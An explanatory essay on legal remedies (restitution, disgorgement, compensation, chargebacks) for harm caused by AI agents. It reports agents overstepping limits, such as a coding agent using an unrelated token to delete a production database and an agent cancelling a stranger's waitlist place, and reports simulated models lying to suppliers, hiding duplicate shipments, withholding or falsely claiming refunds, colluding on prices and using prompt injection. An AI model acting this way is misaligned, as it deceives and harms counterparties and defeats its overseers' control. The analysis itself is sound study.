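# Returning gains and compensating victims when AI agents cause harm

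## Restitution, disgorgement and compensation: what each one does

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending payments, placing orders or changing records, without a person approving each one. Businesses and individuals use agents to sell, buy, negotiate, trade and operate software. When an agent goes wrong, somebody can lose money, and sometimes the business or person behind the agent ends up with that money. The law has several remedies, which differ in what they measure and who receives the money, and they can produce quite different sums on the same facts.

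An agent's actions usually involve several parties. The developer makes the underlying model, as Anthropic makes Claude. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work under its own name or for its own purposes, and it normally chooses which accounts and systems the agent can reach. The user is the person who gives the agent its task, if that is not the deployer. If a bank offers its customers an agent that moves money, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. The counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the agent's transaction. Real cases are often more complicated. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds cloud providers, and companies that customise another company's model, to those who may share responsibility.

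An AI agent owns nothing and cannot pay, so every remedy is directed at a person or a company. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the Australian technology lawyer Hayden Delaney as saying, "Only a legal person can be liable at law." US regulators seem to agree. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". The remedies differ in what the person or company held liable must do.

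### What each remedy measures

Restitution means returning what someone received, or its value, to the person it came from. The usual legal ground is unjust enrichment, meaning the recipient has a benefit it has no right to keep. Restitution can be owed even if nobody behaved badly. If a firm's purchasing agent pays a $500 invoice twice, the supplier has to return the second $500 even though it did nothing wrong.

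Disgorgement means giving up the profit from a wrong, regardless of how much the victim lost. The amount is normally net profit, which is the receipts from the wrong minus the legitimate costs of earning them. Disgorgement requires wrongdoing. A regulator may pass the money on to the victims, or it may go to the treasury.

Compensation is payment measured by the victim's loss, whatever the wrongdoer gained. It can cover the initial loss and also consequential loss, the further harm that follows from it.

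Fines and injunctions often accompany these remedies. A fine is a punishment, and the state keeps the money. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and it transfers no money.

Even lawyers use these words loosely. American criminal courts often order "restitution" equal to the victim's loss, which is compensation. The safest way to read an order or settlement is to ignore the label and check what the sum measures and who receives it.

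### A phone company's sales agent

Suppose a phone company deploys an AI sales agent and rewards it for conversations that lead to bigger bills. The agent falsely tells 40,000 customers that their cheap plan has ended and moves them to a more expensive plan that is worth no more to them. The company is the deployer, the customers are the counterparties, and there is no separate user because the company sets the task.

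Each customer overpays $30, for a total of $1.2m. Serving the more expensive plan costs the company $200,000, so its net profit is $1.0m. The higher bills also overdraw some customers' bank accounts, and their banks charge 3,000 fees of $50, which adds $150,000. The customers therefore lose $1.35m in total.

| Remedy | What it measures | Sum | Who receives it | Company afterwards | Customers afterwards |
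|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | +$1.0m | −$1.35m |
| Restitution | What the customers overpaid | $1.2m | Customers | −$0.2m | −$0.15m |
| Disgorgement | The company's net profit | $1.0m | A court or regulator, which may pass it on | $0 | −$0.35m if it passes the money on, otherwise −$1.35m |
| Compensation | The customers' whole loss | $1.35m | Customers | −$0.35m | $0 |
| A fine of, say, $1.0m | Whatever the statute or regulator sets | $1.0m | The state | $0 | −$1.35m |
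| Injunction | Nothing | None | Nobody | +$1.0m | −$1.35m |

The three main sums differ for two reasons. First, the phone company has already spent $200,000 serving the plan, so a full refund leaves it worse off than if the agent had told the truth, while disgorgement of net profit puts it back where it started. Second, the company never had the $150,000 that customers lost in bank fees, so a remedy based only on its receipts or profit cannot cover them. Compensation can, if the customers can show that the false message led to the fees.

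The fees also cost some customers more than others. If each fee hit a different customer, 37,000 people lost $30 and the 3,000 whose accounts went overdrawn lost $80. An equal split of the $1.35m would give everybody $33.75, which is $3.75 too much for most of them and $46.25 too little for those who went overdrawn.

These remedies overlap, so a court should not simply add them up. All three together would take $3.55m from the company for a $1.35m loss, and a customer who has her $30 back cannot claim it again. A sensible order might return the $1.2m and add $150,000 for the fees. A regulator could still impose a fine, which serves a separate purpose. An injunction would also be worthwhile, because without one the agent could be sending the same false message next month.

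Disgorgement is weaker than compensation in this example only because the customers lost more than the company made. It is the stronger remedy when the gain exceeds the provable losses. For example, a trading agent may make a large profit from confidential information while each counterparty's loss is tiny or impossible to prove. Compensation would then leave the wrongdoer with almost all of the profit. In *Sripetch v. SEC*, the US Supreme Court took up the question of whether the SEC can take such a profit without showing that any victim lost money.

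### PocketOS: a loss and no gain

In the opposite case, an agent does damage that enriches nobody. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, had a coding agent doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. The agent came from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

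The agent hit a credential mismatch. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent then looked for an API token, a digital key that lets software send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

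On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy of the data and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

He wrote that account, which describes three months of reservations as gone, before Railway recovered the data. Railway had separate disaster backups, and its team restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane that Sunday, as Leib (2026) reported for the American broadcaster ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

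Restitution would do almost nothing here, because nobody received the deleted data and so nobody can give it back. Nor did any company profit from the deletion, however careless it may have been, so there is nothing to disgorge. Restitution might still apply to some subscription fees. Crane mentioned that his newest customers were missing from the restored copy of the database while the payment processor Stripe kept billing them, and PocketOS might owe them a refund for any days it charged them for software they could not use.

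That leaves compensation. Railway's recovery sharply reduced the loss, but Leib still reports about 30 hours of chaos. The remaining loss is consequential: wages for the emergency work, perhaps some lost rentals, and any damage to PocketOS's reputation. Crane gives no dollar figure for any of this in his post, though he says he had contacted legal counsel.

There are also two groups of victims. The rental firms lost at least a morning's business and had no dealings with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. PocketOS is also a victim, but as the deployer it put the agent to work and had stored the token where the agent could find it. Crane says he made the token for managing web addresses and that Railway gave no warning it could also delete data. Cooper, in a statement to ABC News, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions. This dispute over fault would have to be resolved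 before any claim for compensation could be decided.

After the data came back, the most useful repair was a change to the product that a court might otherwise have had to order. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that deletions sent through its API would stay reversible for 48 hours, as deletions from its dashboard already were. It gave the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

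### The fitness class: a gain that was not money

In the second real case, an agent did take something from one person to benefit another, but it was a place in a queue. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, used OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model to messaging apps and other services, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. He asked the agent to get him into a popular fitness class. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was also fourth on a waiting list, and the agent cancelled the reservation of the person at the top, which moved Bird to third.

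This happened in April 2026 and became public in August, amid the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) described both incidents. Some summaries say the stranger lost a place in the class itself. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, was more precise. ASD (2026) said the agent removed another customer from a waiting list, in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and could not reverse the removal.

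The evidence is fairly thin, resting on Bird's own account and the messages his agent sent him. He declined to speak to the BBC and has deleted his blog post about the episode, according to the BBC report in Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The Next Web reports that the agent made the cancellation before Bird asked to move up the list, while testing what the system would permit. The BBC reports that he asked first, in which case he looks a good deal more responsible for what followed.

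Restitution in its simplest form, restoring the person to the top of the list, fits this case best. Bird asked the agent to do this, but it could not. The gym's booking software checked whose account was in use when someone joined a list but not when someone cancelled, so an outsider could remove a stranger but not put them back. The gym could presumably have fixed the list by hand before the class. After the class, the place is worthless, and the only remedy left is compensation for missing the class, and only if the person would have got in and wanted to go.

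Disgorgement would have Bird give up his new position and his early bookings. That is fair, but it does not help the stranger. It also misses part of the benefit, because the people who had been second and third moved up a place too. They did nothing wrong and probably never knew.

No one is going to sue over this, and the removed member may not know there is anything to sue about. The *Andrew Bird* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, lists that member among those harmed. It lists Bird as the deployer, since he set the agent up himself, and Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as developers. Nobody appears to have contacted the removed member, whom the agent identified to Bird only by a string of letters and digits. The only repair was for the benefit of other members, when Bird had the agent write to the booking-software company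 to report the flaw.

### How often victims receive money

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. It reports compensation in 65 of them (6.13%), and AI companies paid in 53 of those 65.

The researchers read through the incidents and picked out 671 that were followed by a tangible response, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. They drew up a list of ten kinds of response from a random 200 of those, then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, check every incident against the list. On a test sample of 200 incidents, its labels for the kind of response matched those of human coders 87% of the time.

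Compensation in this study means money or other material help given to the people who suffered the harm. Fines are counted separately, in a category with bans, criminal charges and dismissals that appeared in 114 incidents. Whoever caused the harm made a public statement, which could be an apology or a flat denial, in 541 incidents, about eight times as many as those in which victims were compensated.

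The true count of payments could be noticeably higher or lower than 65. An error rate of 13% is large for a category that appears in about one incident in sixteen, and the 87% is an average over all ten kinds of response. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIAAIC draws mainly on news reports, which favour prominent cases and can miss what companies do privately, such as quiet refunds. Many of the lawsuits were still running, and some may end in payment.

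The 1,060 incidents in the denominator also include many that involved no financial loss, such as the uproar over a FaceApp photo filter that reinforced racist beauty standards. The share of out-of-pocket victims who recovered their money is therefore probably higher than this figure, but nobody has measured it.

The study is also not about agents. The payments it found include $2.5m from DoorDash over misleading tipping practices, and €3,800 that a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over damaging autocomplete suggestions. An agent that handles payments leaves transaction records, which should make its victims easier to find and repay than the target of an autocomplete suggestion. The fitness class shows that this will not always be true.

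### The order of the work

Remedying harm caused by an agent takes five steps, and each is easier once the previous one is done. The first is to judge the conduct. The phone company's message was false, so the company's $1.2m gain was wrongful. If the cheap plan had really ended, the same gain might have come from an ordinary price rise.

The next step is to reverse whatever can still be reversed. This often cannot wait for a verdict on the conduct, because the chance to undo things expires. Railway's customers have 48 hours, and a waiting-list place is good only until the class starts. Reversal also reduces the remaining claims. Once PocketOS had its data back, a claim for three months of lost bookings became a claim for a weekend's disruption.

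The third job is attribution, or deciding which of the developer, the deployer, the user and the companies in between should answer for what is left. The sum is worth calculating only after that, because it can depend on who is paying. The phone company made $1.0m from the false message. The developer of the model it used may have made a few thousand dollars in fees, so disgorgement from the developer would yield very little even if a court found it partly to blame.

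The last step is to distribute the money. Someone has to find the 40,000 customers, work out which of them also paid a bank fee, and pay each one $30 or $80.

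## Deciding whether an agent's gain was wrongful

The phone company's gain is easy to judge because its agent sent customers a false message. Other gains are harder to judge. Suppose a purchasing agent gets a supplier's price down from $2.55 to $2.45 a can. Whether its deployer may keep the ten cents a can depends on how the agent got the lower price. The law has no general rule against profiting at someone else's expense. For example, a shop may keep the profit it makes by attracting a rival's customers with lower prices. The law has a limited set of grounds for taking a gain back, and the deployer keeps a gain that fits none of them.

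The *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011) is the fullest list of those grounds in the United States. It is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. American courts often follow it but do not have to. Other countries define some of the grounds differently, though a lawyer in London or Singapore would recognise the categories.

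### Sorting the gain

The procedure is to ask what made the money move, starting at the top of this table and working down.

| Where the gain came from | Legal ground | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody's mistake | Mistaken payment, a form of unjust enrichment | Give it back, even if nobody did wrong |
| A false statement | Fraud or misrepresentation | Give it back, and the profit too if the deployer knew or ran a known risk |
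| A broken promise | Breach of contract | Pay the victim's loss; give up the profit only if the breach was opportunistic |
| An agreement with rivals | Competition law | Buyers recover what they overpaid, tripled under US federal law |
| Access or use without permission | Interference with a protected interest | Pay for what the agent took or used, and often give up the profit |
| Better bargaining and nothing above | None | Keep it |

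Mistake is listed first because it is the easiest ground to prove. The payer has to show that it did not owe the money and paid in error, which doesn't require reading the agent's logs or establishing what the deployer knew. If a gain fits several rows, the claimant will normally choose whichever ground is easiest to prove or pays most.

Fraud ordinarily requires a knowing lie, and an agent has no state of mind that a court recognises. This matters less for restitution, because under the Restatement a false statement about something important lets the victim undo the transfer even if the speaker believed it. Knowledge matters more when the claimant also wants the wrongdoer's profit. The Restatement keeps that remedy mainly for conscious wrongdoers, who include anyone who goes ahead despite a known risk of violating another person's rights. A deployer that saw its agent invent facts in testing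 and then used it with real suppliers would have trouble arguing that it was not a conscious wrongdoer.

### The vending machine tests

Most of the detailed evidence that agents take value in these ways comes from simulations. The best known are by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers on the web, haggles with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score.

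The vending tests' instructions tell the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In the July 2026 Arena test, which matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, the models could also write to a management address. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every message there got the same automated reply and no action followed. The tests therefore show what models do when they are scored only on profit and their complaints lead to no action. They don't show how often agents in real businesses behave this way, and a sensible deployer would write different instructions.

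*Make Me a Million-Bench*, one of Andon Labs' newer tests, has AI models invent businesses and compete for profit with real money. The businesses on its page have little to give back so far. A site called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503.

### Keeping what somebody sent by mistake

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 through six solo games each and four Arena games together. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and that Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding them.

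A real supplier could recover the goods or their value in both cases, just as the firm that paid its invoice twice could recover the extra payment. Concealment weakens the recipient's position. Someone who spends a mistaken payment in good faith has a defence, called change of position, that can reduce or eliminate the debt. A deployer whose agent spotted the duplicate and recorded a plan to hide it would struggle to use that defence.

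Mistakes about price are harder, because the parties have a contract. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered such a mistake in trades between two computer programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Someone who knows the other side is mistaken about a contract's terms generally cannot enforce it. The court asked whether the person who wrote B2C2's program had that knowledge. He had set the price as a fallback, without meaning to exploit anyone's error, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

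That test fits modern agents poorly. Nobody at the deployer writes a rule for each price, and the agent may notice an error only when it sees the price. If the agent logs, in effect, that the seller has misplaced a decimal point and it should buy quickly, the case looks more like a human trader exploiting an obvious mistake. A court that considered only the programmer's state of mind would let the deployer keep the money, while one that treated the log as the deployer's knowledge would not. The second result seems to me better policy, but the Singapore majority's reasoning does not support it.

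### Invented quotes

A model can misremember a price, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. A court could use much the same test.

All three of the September models told such lies to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. It had asked for that price and been refused, but the new supplier matched it. In another run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45, when the real price was $2.55. This is the ten-cent gain from the start of this section, and it is returnable because of the lie.

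Negotiators often bluff, and the law tolerates some of it. A buyer who says "I can't pay more than a dollar" is describing their own intentions, and the seller should be skeptical. But "My supplier charges me a dollar" is a factual claim about a third party. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had raised the rent by inventing a rival offer for the premises. An agent that makes up a supplier's quote does the same thing from the buyer's side.

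Agents working for consumers do it too. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes six assistants that had to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim window had closed. They could read the live web, but Vals AI, which tests AI models, intercepted their outgoing messages and simulated the replies. Claude Fable 5.1 falsely told organisations that the illness of the user's mother explained the late request. A train company that paid because of this falsehood could have recovered the £350 from the user. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the local MP's office. A company that paid only to stop the emails would have no such claim unless they contained a falsehood or an unlawful threat.

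Lying was not necessary for a high score. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance of the models compared, $15,515. Opus 5.5, which did lie, averaged $9,235.

### Withheld refunds

In the July test, Claude Opus 5 refunded its customers $8.54 across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) with no clear penalty.

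The gap between the two models is about $108 a game. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it played alone, so refusing refunds was probably worth about 1% of a year's takings. This estimate is rough because the two models had different customers and some of the demands may have been unjustified. Sol chose to pay $655, which may not be what it owed.

Keeping money owed as a refund is a breach of contract, and the customer can recover the price, but few customers would sue over a two-dollar drink. For breaches that are this easy to get away with, the Restatement has a remedy called disgorgement for opportunistic breach. It requires that the breach be deliberate and profitable, and that ordinary damages protect the victim too little. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015). Nebraska had knowingly risked taking more than its share of a river's water, which was worth more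 on its farms than on those in Kansas. The court ordered it to pay $3.7m for Kansas's loss and a further $1.8m of its own gain. A court could plausibly treat a deployer the same way if its agent ignored thousands of valid refund requests because each was too small to fight over.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026, reports that earlier Claude models went beyond silence and lied about paying refunds. A customer who stops asking for her refund because the agent falsely says it is on the way has a claim for deception as well as breach. Andon Labs found that, among newer models, Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

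### Price-fixing

In the July test, all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting the technology site TechCrunch). *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a fuller account in Ukrainian, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the management address and demanded that management punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

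Under section 1 of the US Sherman Act, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in itself, even though one of them cheated a day later. Buyers can sue for three times what they overpaid. If competition would have brought the price to $1.80, a customer who paid $2.14 overpaid by 34 cents and could claim $1.02. The rivals whom Sol undercut have a much weaker claim. Sol took their sales by falsely promising to keep prices high, but courts do not help one member of a cartel recover its share from another. By TechRepublic's count, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, and the same reasoning applies to any that were promises not to undercut.

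How often this happens varies a great deal between models, even consecutive ones:

- Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.
- Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It had recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act.
- Opus 5.5, tested two months later, considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, and never took part. Andon Labs found no collusion by GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7 either.

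Emails proposing a floor of $2.15 make the agreement easy to prove. The case is harder when agents never communicate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI pricing agents compete in a simulated market where each could see the others' past prices. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Customers lose just as much money this way. But American law requires an agreement, and firms that only follow each other's prices have not made one, so each deployer would probably keep the gain. Some scholars think the law should change for this reason. A workable rule would have to distinguish high prices that algorithms sustain by punishing discounts from high prices that reflect high costs.

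### Access and use without permission

Fraud and price-fixing depend on the victim's decision to pay. An agent can also bypass that decision by using an account, system or file without permission. The fitness-class agent did this when it cancelled a stranger's waiting-list place. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed more serious intrusions, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests.

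A gain can be wrongful even if the victim lost no money. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (1946), a company in Washington state secretly used an egg-washing machine that another man had stored next door. The owner had no use for the machine at the time and it was not damaged, but he still recovered money for the labour the company had saved. An agent that runs its jobs on somebody else's idle servers is in much the same position as the egg company. If the agent instead copies a rival's confidential price list, American trade secret law lets the rival recover the profit from the list.

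Financial trouble may make such conduct more likely. In *Claude Coke* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the options available to struggling businesses were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web.

### A stronger agent against a weaker one

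That leaves the gains at the bottom of the table. In Project Deal, an experiment that Anthropic described in April 2026, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In parallel rounds, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got prices that were better by a few dollars, on items that sold for about $20 on average. The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice that they had done worse.

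Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where AI buyers and sellers haggled over consumer products. Some models got significantly better deals than others for the people they represented, and some weaker models went over budget or accepted unreasonable terms.

Suppose a seller would take $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Evenly matched agents might settle at $80, while a much better selling agent gets $92. The buyer has paid $12 more than she might have, but she still has a bicycle worth $100 to her, and nobody lied to her. Under the Restatement, a valid contract settles what the parties owe each other, which rules out an unjust enrichment claim over the price. American law has allowed people to profit from knowing more since at least *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), in which a merchant bought tobacco after learning, before the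 seller did, that a war had ended. The Supreme Court held that he had no duty to share the news.

There are reasons to be uneasy about extending that rule to agents. A human who bargains badly can learn or walk away, while a person with a weak agent may lose a few dollars on every purchase and never find out. The losses could also fall mainly on people who cannot afford a better model. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, but they usually require both an unfair process and grossly unfair terms, and $92 for a $100 bicycle is far from grossly unfair. There is also no obvious fair price to restore. If $80 were the standard, every good negotiator would owe refunds. Telling users how their agent performs against others would address the unfairness more directly than restitution.

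The gain may have to be returned if the stronger agent does something other than bargain. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by competition entrants and saw some use prompt injection, which is text written so that the other side's model treats it as an instruction. Telling an agent to ignore its owner's price limit bypasses the owner's decision, as a stolen password would, rather than persuading the agent. The better view is that any gain from this is returnable. The mistake rule also applies if the stronger agent detects that the weaker one has confused dollars with cents.

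A conflict of interest can also make a gain wrongful. Suppose a marketplace gives buyers a free agent, charges sellers for a much better one, and takes a percentage of each sale. If the marketplace has told buyers that their agent works for them, it may owe them a duty of loyalty, and someone who breaches that duty can be required to give up the profit even if the price was fair.

### When the product itself does harm

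All of these grounds require an identifiable wrong in a particular transaction. In *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (2024), Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan propose a broader claim against companies that profit from harmful algorithms. They wrote about social media platforms, but their argument could also apply to businesses that sell or deploy agents.

A platform's algorithm chooses what each user sees to hold their attention, because attention sells advertising. Some of what holds attention does harm, and the platform knows it. Facebook's internal research, which Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, is the standard example. Suing for compensation rarely works, because the harm is spread over millions of people and each would have to prove that the algorithm caused their share. A claim for unjust enrichment avoids that difficulty because it is based on the defendant's gain. On this argument,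 nobody should profit from their own wrong, so the platform should give up its profit from the harmful algorithm. That would also remove its reason for using one.

The money may have come at the users' expense even though advertisers paid it willingly and got their advertisements. "Expense" in this area of law can mean the violation of a right, with or without a financial loss, as the owner of the egg-washing machine found. A federal appeals court took that view of California law in 2020, when it allowed Facebook users to seek the profits from tracking their browsing on other websites. But those users could point to a right over their personal information, and a right not to be shown upsetting or addictive material is much less established. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument, because knowing that a product does harm, as car makers know that some of their cars will kill people,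 is not enough to make selling it a wrong against each person harmed.

The other objection is that the platform would have earned most of its advertising revenue with a harmless algorithm, so only the extra revenue from the harmful one is profit from the wrong. The harm may not have caused even that extra revenue. A feed that keeps a teenager awake earns money from her attention, and her lost sleep is a by-product. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's approach can still work if the extra revenue is measurable. Platforms often have the evidence, because they test new versions of an algorithm on some users and compare the results.

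Neither objection has much force in the case of the vending machine agents. When an agent withholds a $2 refund, the $2 belongs to the customer and the gain comes entirely from withholding it. The objections are stronger when a company sells coding agents that rarely stop to ask permission. Customers may like the speed and buy more subscriptions, but occasionally an agent deletes someone's database, as happened to PocketOS. The company earns nothing from the deletion. To recover the company's profits, a claimant would have to show that leaving out the permission step wronged her, and then how many subscriptions the company sold because of that omission.

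## Freezing and reversing an agent's transactions

A lawsuit over a wrongful gain can take years. Banks, exchanges and platforms can often return the money within days, because they hold the accounts and their contracts let them reverse transfers. This speed makes reversal the most useful remedy for small losses, but it also means a recipient can lose the money before anyone has asked for their side.

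### From detection to refund

Suppose a hotel owes a linen supplier $4,800 and its purchasing agent sends $48,000 on a Friday night. First, someone has to notice the error. The hotel's payment software might flag any payment more than three times the supplier's usual bill, or the supplier might call the hotel.

The hotel should then cut off the agent's access to the account, because whatever caused the first error may cause another. It should ask its bank to have the supplier's bank hold the money. Next it should save the agent's instructions, the invoice the agent read, its log and the model version, because an update or automatic clean-up can destroy them.

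Notifying the banks and the supplier promptly matters legally as well as practically, because a supplier that spends the money after learning of the error cannot claim to have spent it innocently.

If the supplier agrees, it returns $43,200. If it refuses, the hotel's bank may not be able to help. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a US business generally has to honour any payment its bank processed in good faith under an agreed security procedure, even if the payment was unauthorised. Once the supplier's bank has accepted a wire transfer, cancelling it requires that bank's consent.

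The supplier also deserves a hearing. If it shows that the hotel owes $10,000 on older invoices, it could fairly return $33,200 instead of the full $43,200 that an automatic reversal would take back.

### Card purchases

A chargeback begins when a cardholder disputes a payment with her bank. The bank credits her account and takes the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence such as a delivery record, and the card network decides if the banks still disagree.

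The deadlines depend on the type of payment and complaint. The legal deadlines below come from *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells dispute software to merchants. The card network deadlines come from SeamlessChex's *Visa Chargeback Rules 2026* and a 2021 Visa notice.

| Payment and complaint | Customer's deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card, billing error | 60 days from the first statement showing it | The card issuer has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve it |
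| Visa card, fraud | 120 days | The merchant has 30 days to respond |
| Visa card, merchant went bankrupt before delivering | 120 days from the last expected delivery date, and no more than 540 days from the payment | The merchant's bank may bear the loss |
| US debit card or bank transfer, unauthorised | 60 days from the statement. Reporting within two business days caps the customer's loss at $50 | The bank has 10 business days to investigate, or usually 45 if it credits the account in the meantime |

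Card networks designed chargebacks for stolen cards and missing parcels. Purchases by AI agents produce another kind of complaint, where the customer doesn't want the goods even though "the agent did exactly what it was told to do," as Monica Eaton, who runs the dispute company Chargebacks911, says in *Could agentic AI risk more chargebacks for ecommerce businesses?*.

Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for purchases by AI agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow's summary, the October edition requires a company offering a purchasing agent to verify the cardholder's identity and get her consent. Her instructions must have an expiry date, the agent may use only the criteria she set, and the order confirmation must stay available for 120 days. The cardholder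 is responsible for what the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted by TinyFish. Visa added no special dispute procedure. Mastercard has programmes for identifying agents and recording what the buyer approved, but the law firm FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in its public transaction rules.

FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. The cardholder cannot easily call this fraud, because Visa treats the purchase as hers. She also cannot claim the goods were misdescribed if the merchant described them accurately. She can still use the merchant's returns policy or bring a claim against the agent's provider, though whether the provider is ultimately liable is a separate question.

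A buyer has a stronger case for reversing a payment if she set a $50 limit and the agent spent $90, because the agent was supposed to follow her criteria. Even so, Worldpay, a payment processor, considers it largely unresolved how merchants, card issuers and agent platforms should split losses from anything beyond straightforward fraud. Blocking a payment is easier than disputing it afterwards, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol rejects a payment that exceeds the buyer's limits before it goes through. Google's payment protocol creates a signed record of what the buyer authorised, which is good evidence in a dispute, but Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that it doesn't help when the agent buys something the buyer didn't approve.

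OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, mostly avoids the problem by making users approve every payment with a face scan or similar check. OpenAI plans to add pre-approved purchases.

US credit card law gives consumers slightly broader dispute rights, because they can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight matching every instruction, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck her bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice and warns that some customers will present ordinary regret as a failure to deliver.

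### Debit cards and bank transfers

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer gave somebody her card or code, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker, and the consumer is liable even if that person spends more than she allowed.

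An AI agent with her login details looks a lot like the co-worker. Goodwin considers the consumer's responsibility to her bank largely settled. Chargeflow disagrees, citing a legal analysis by the firm Fenwick and a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association. Chargeflow also found no guidance on agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November 2026. The question is in doubt partly because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither.

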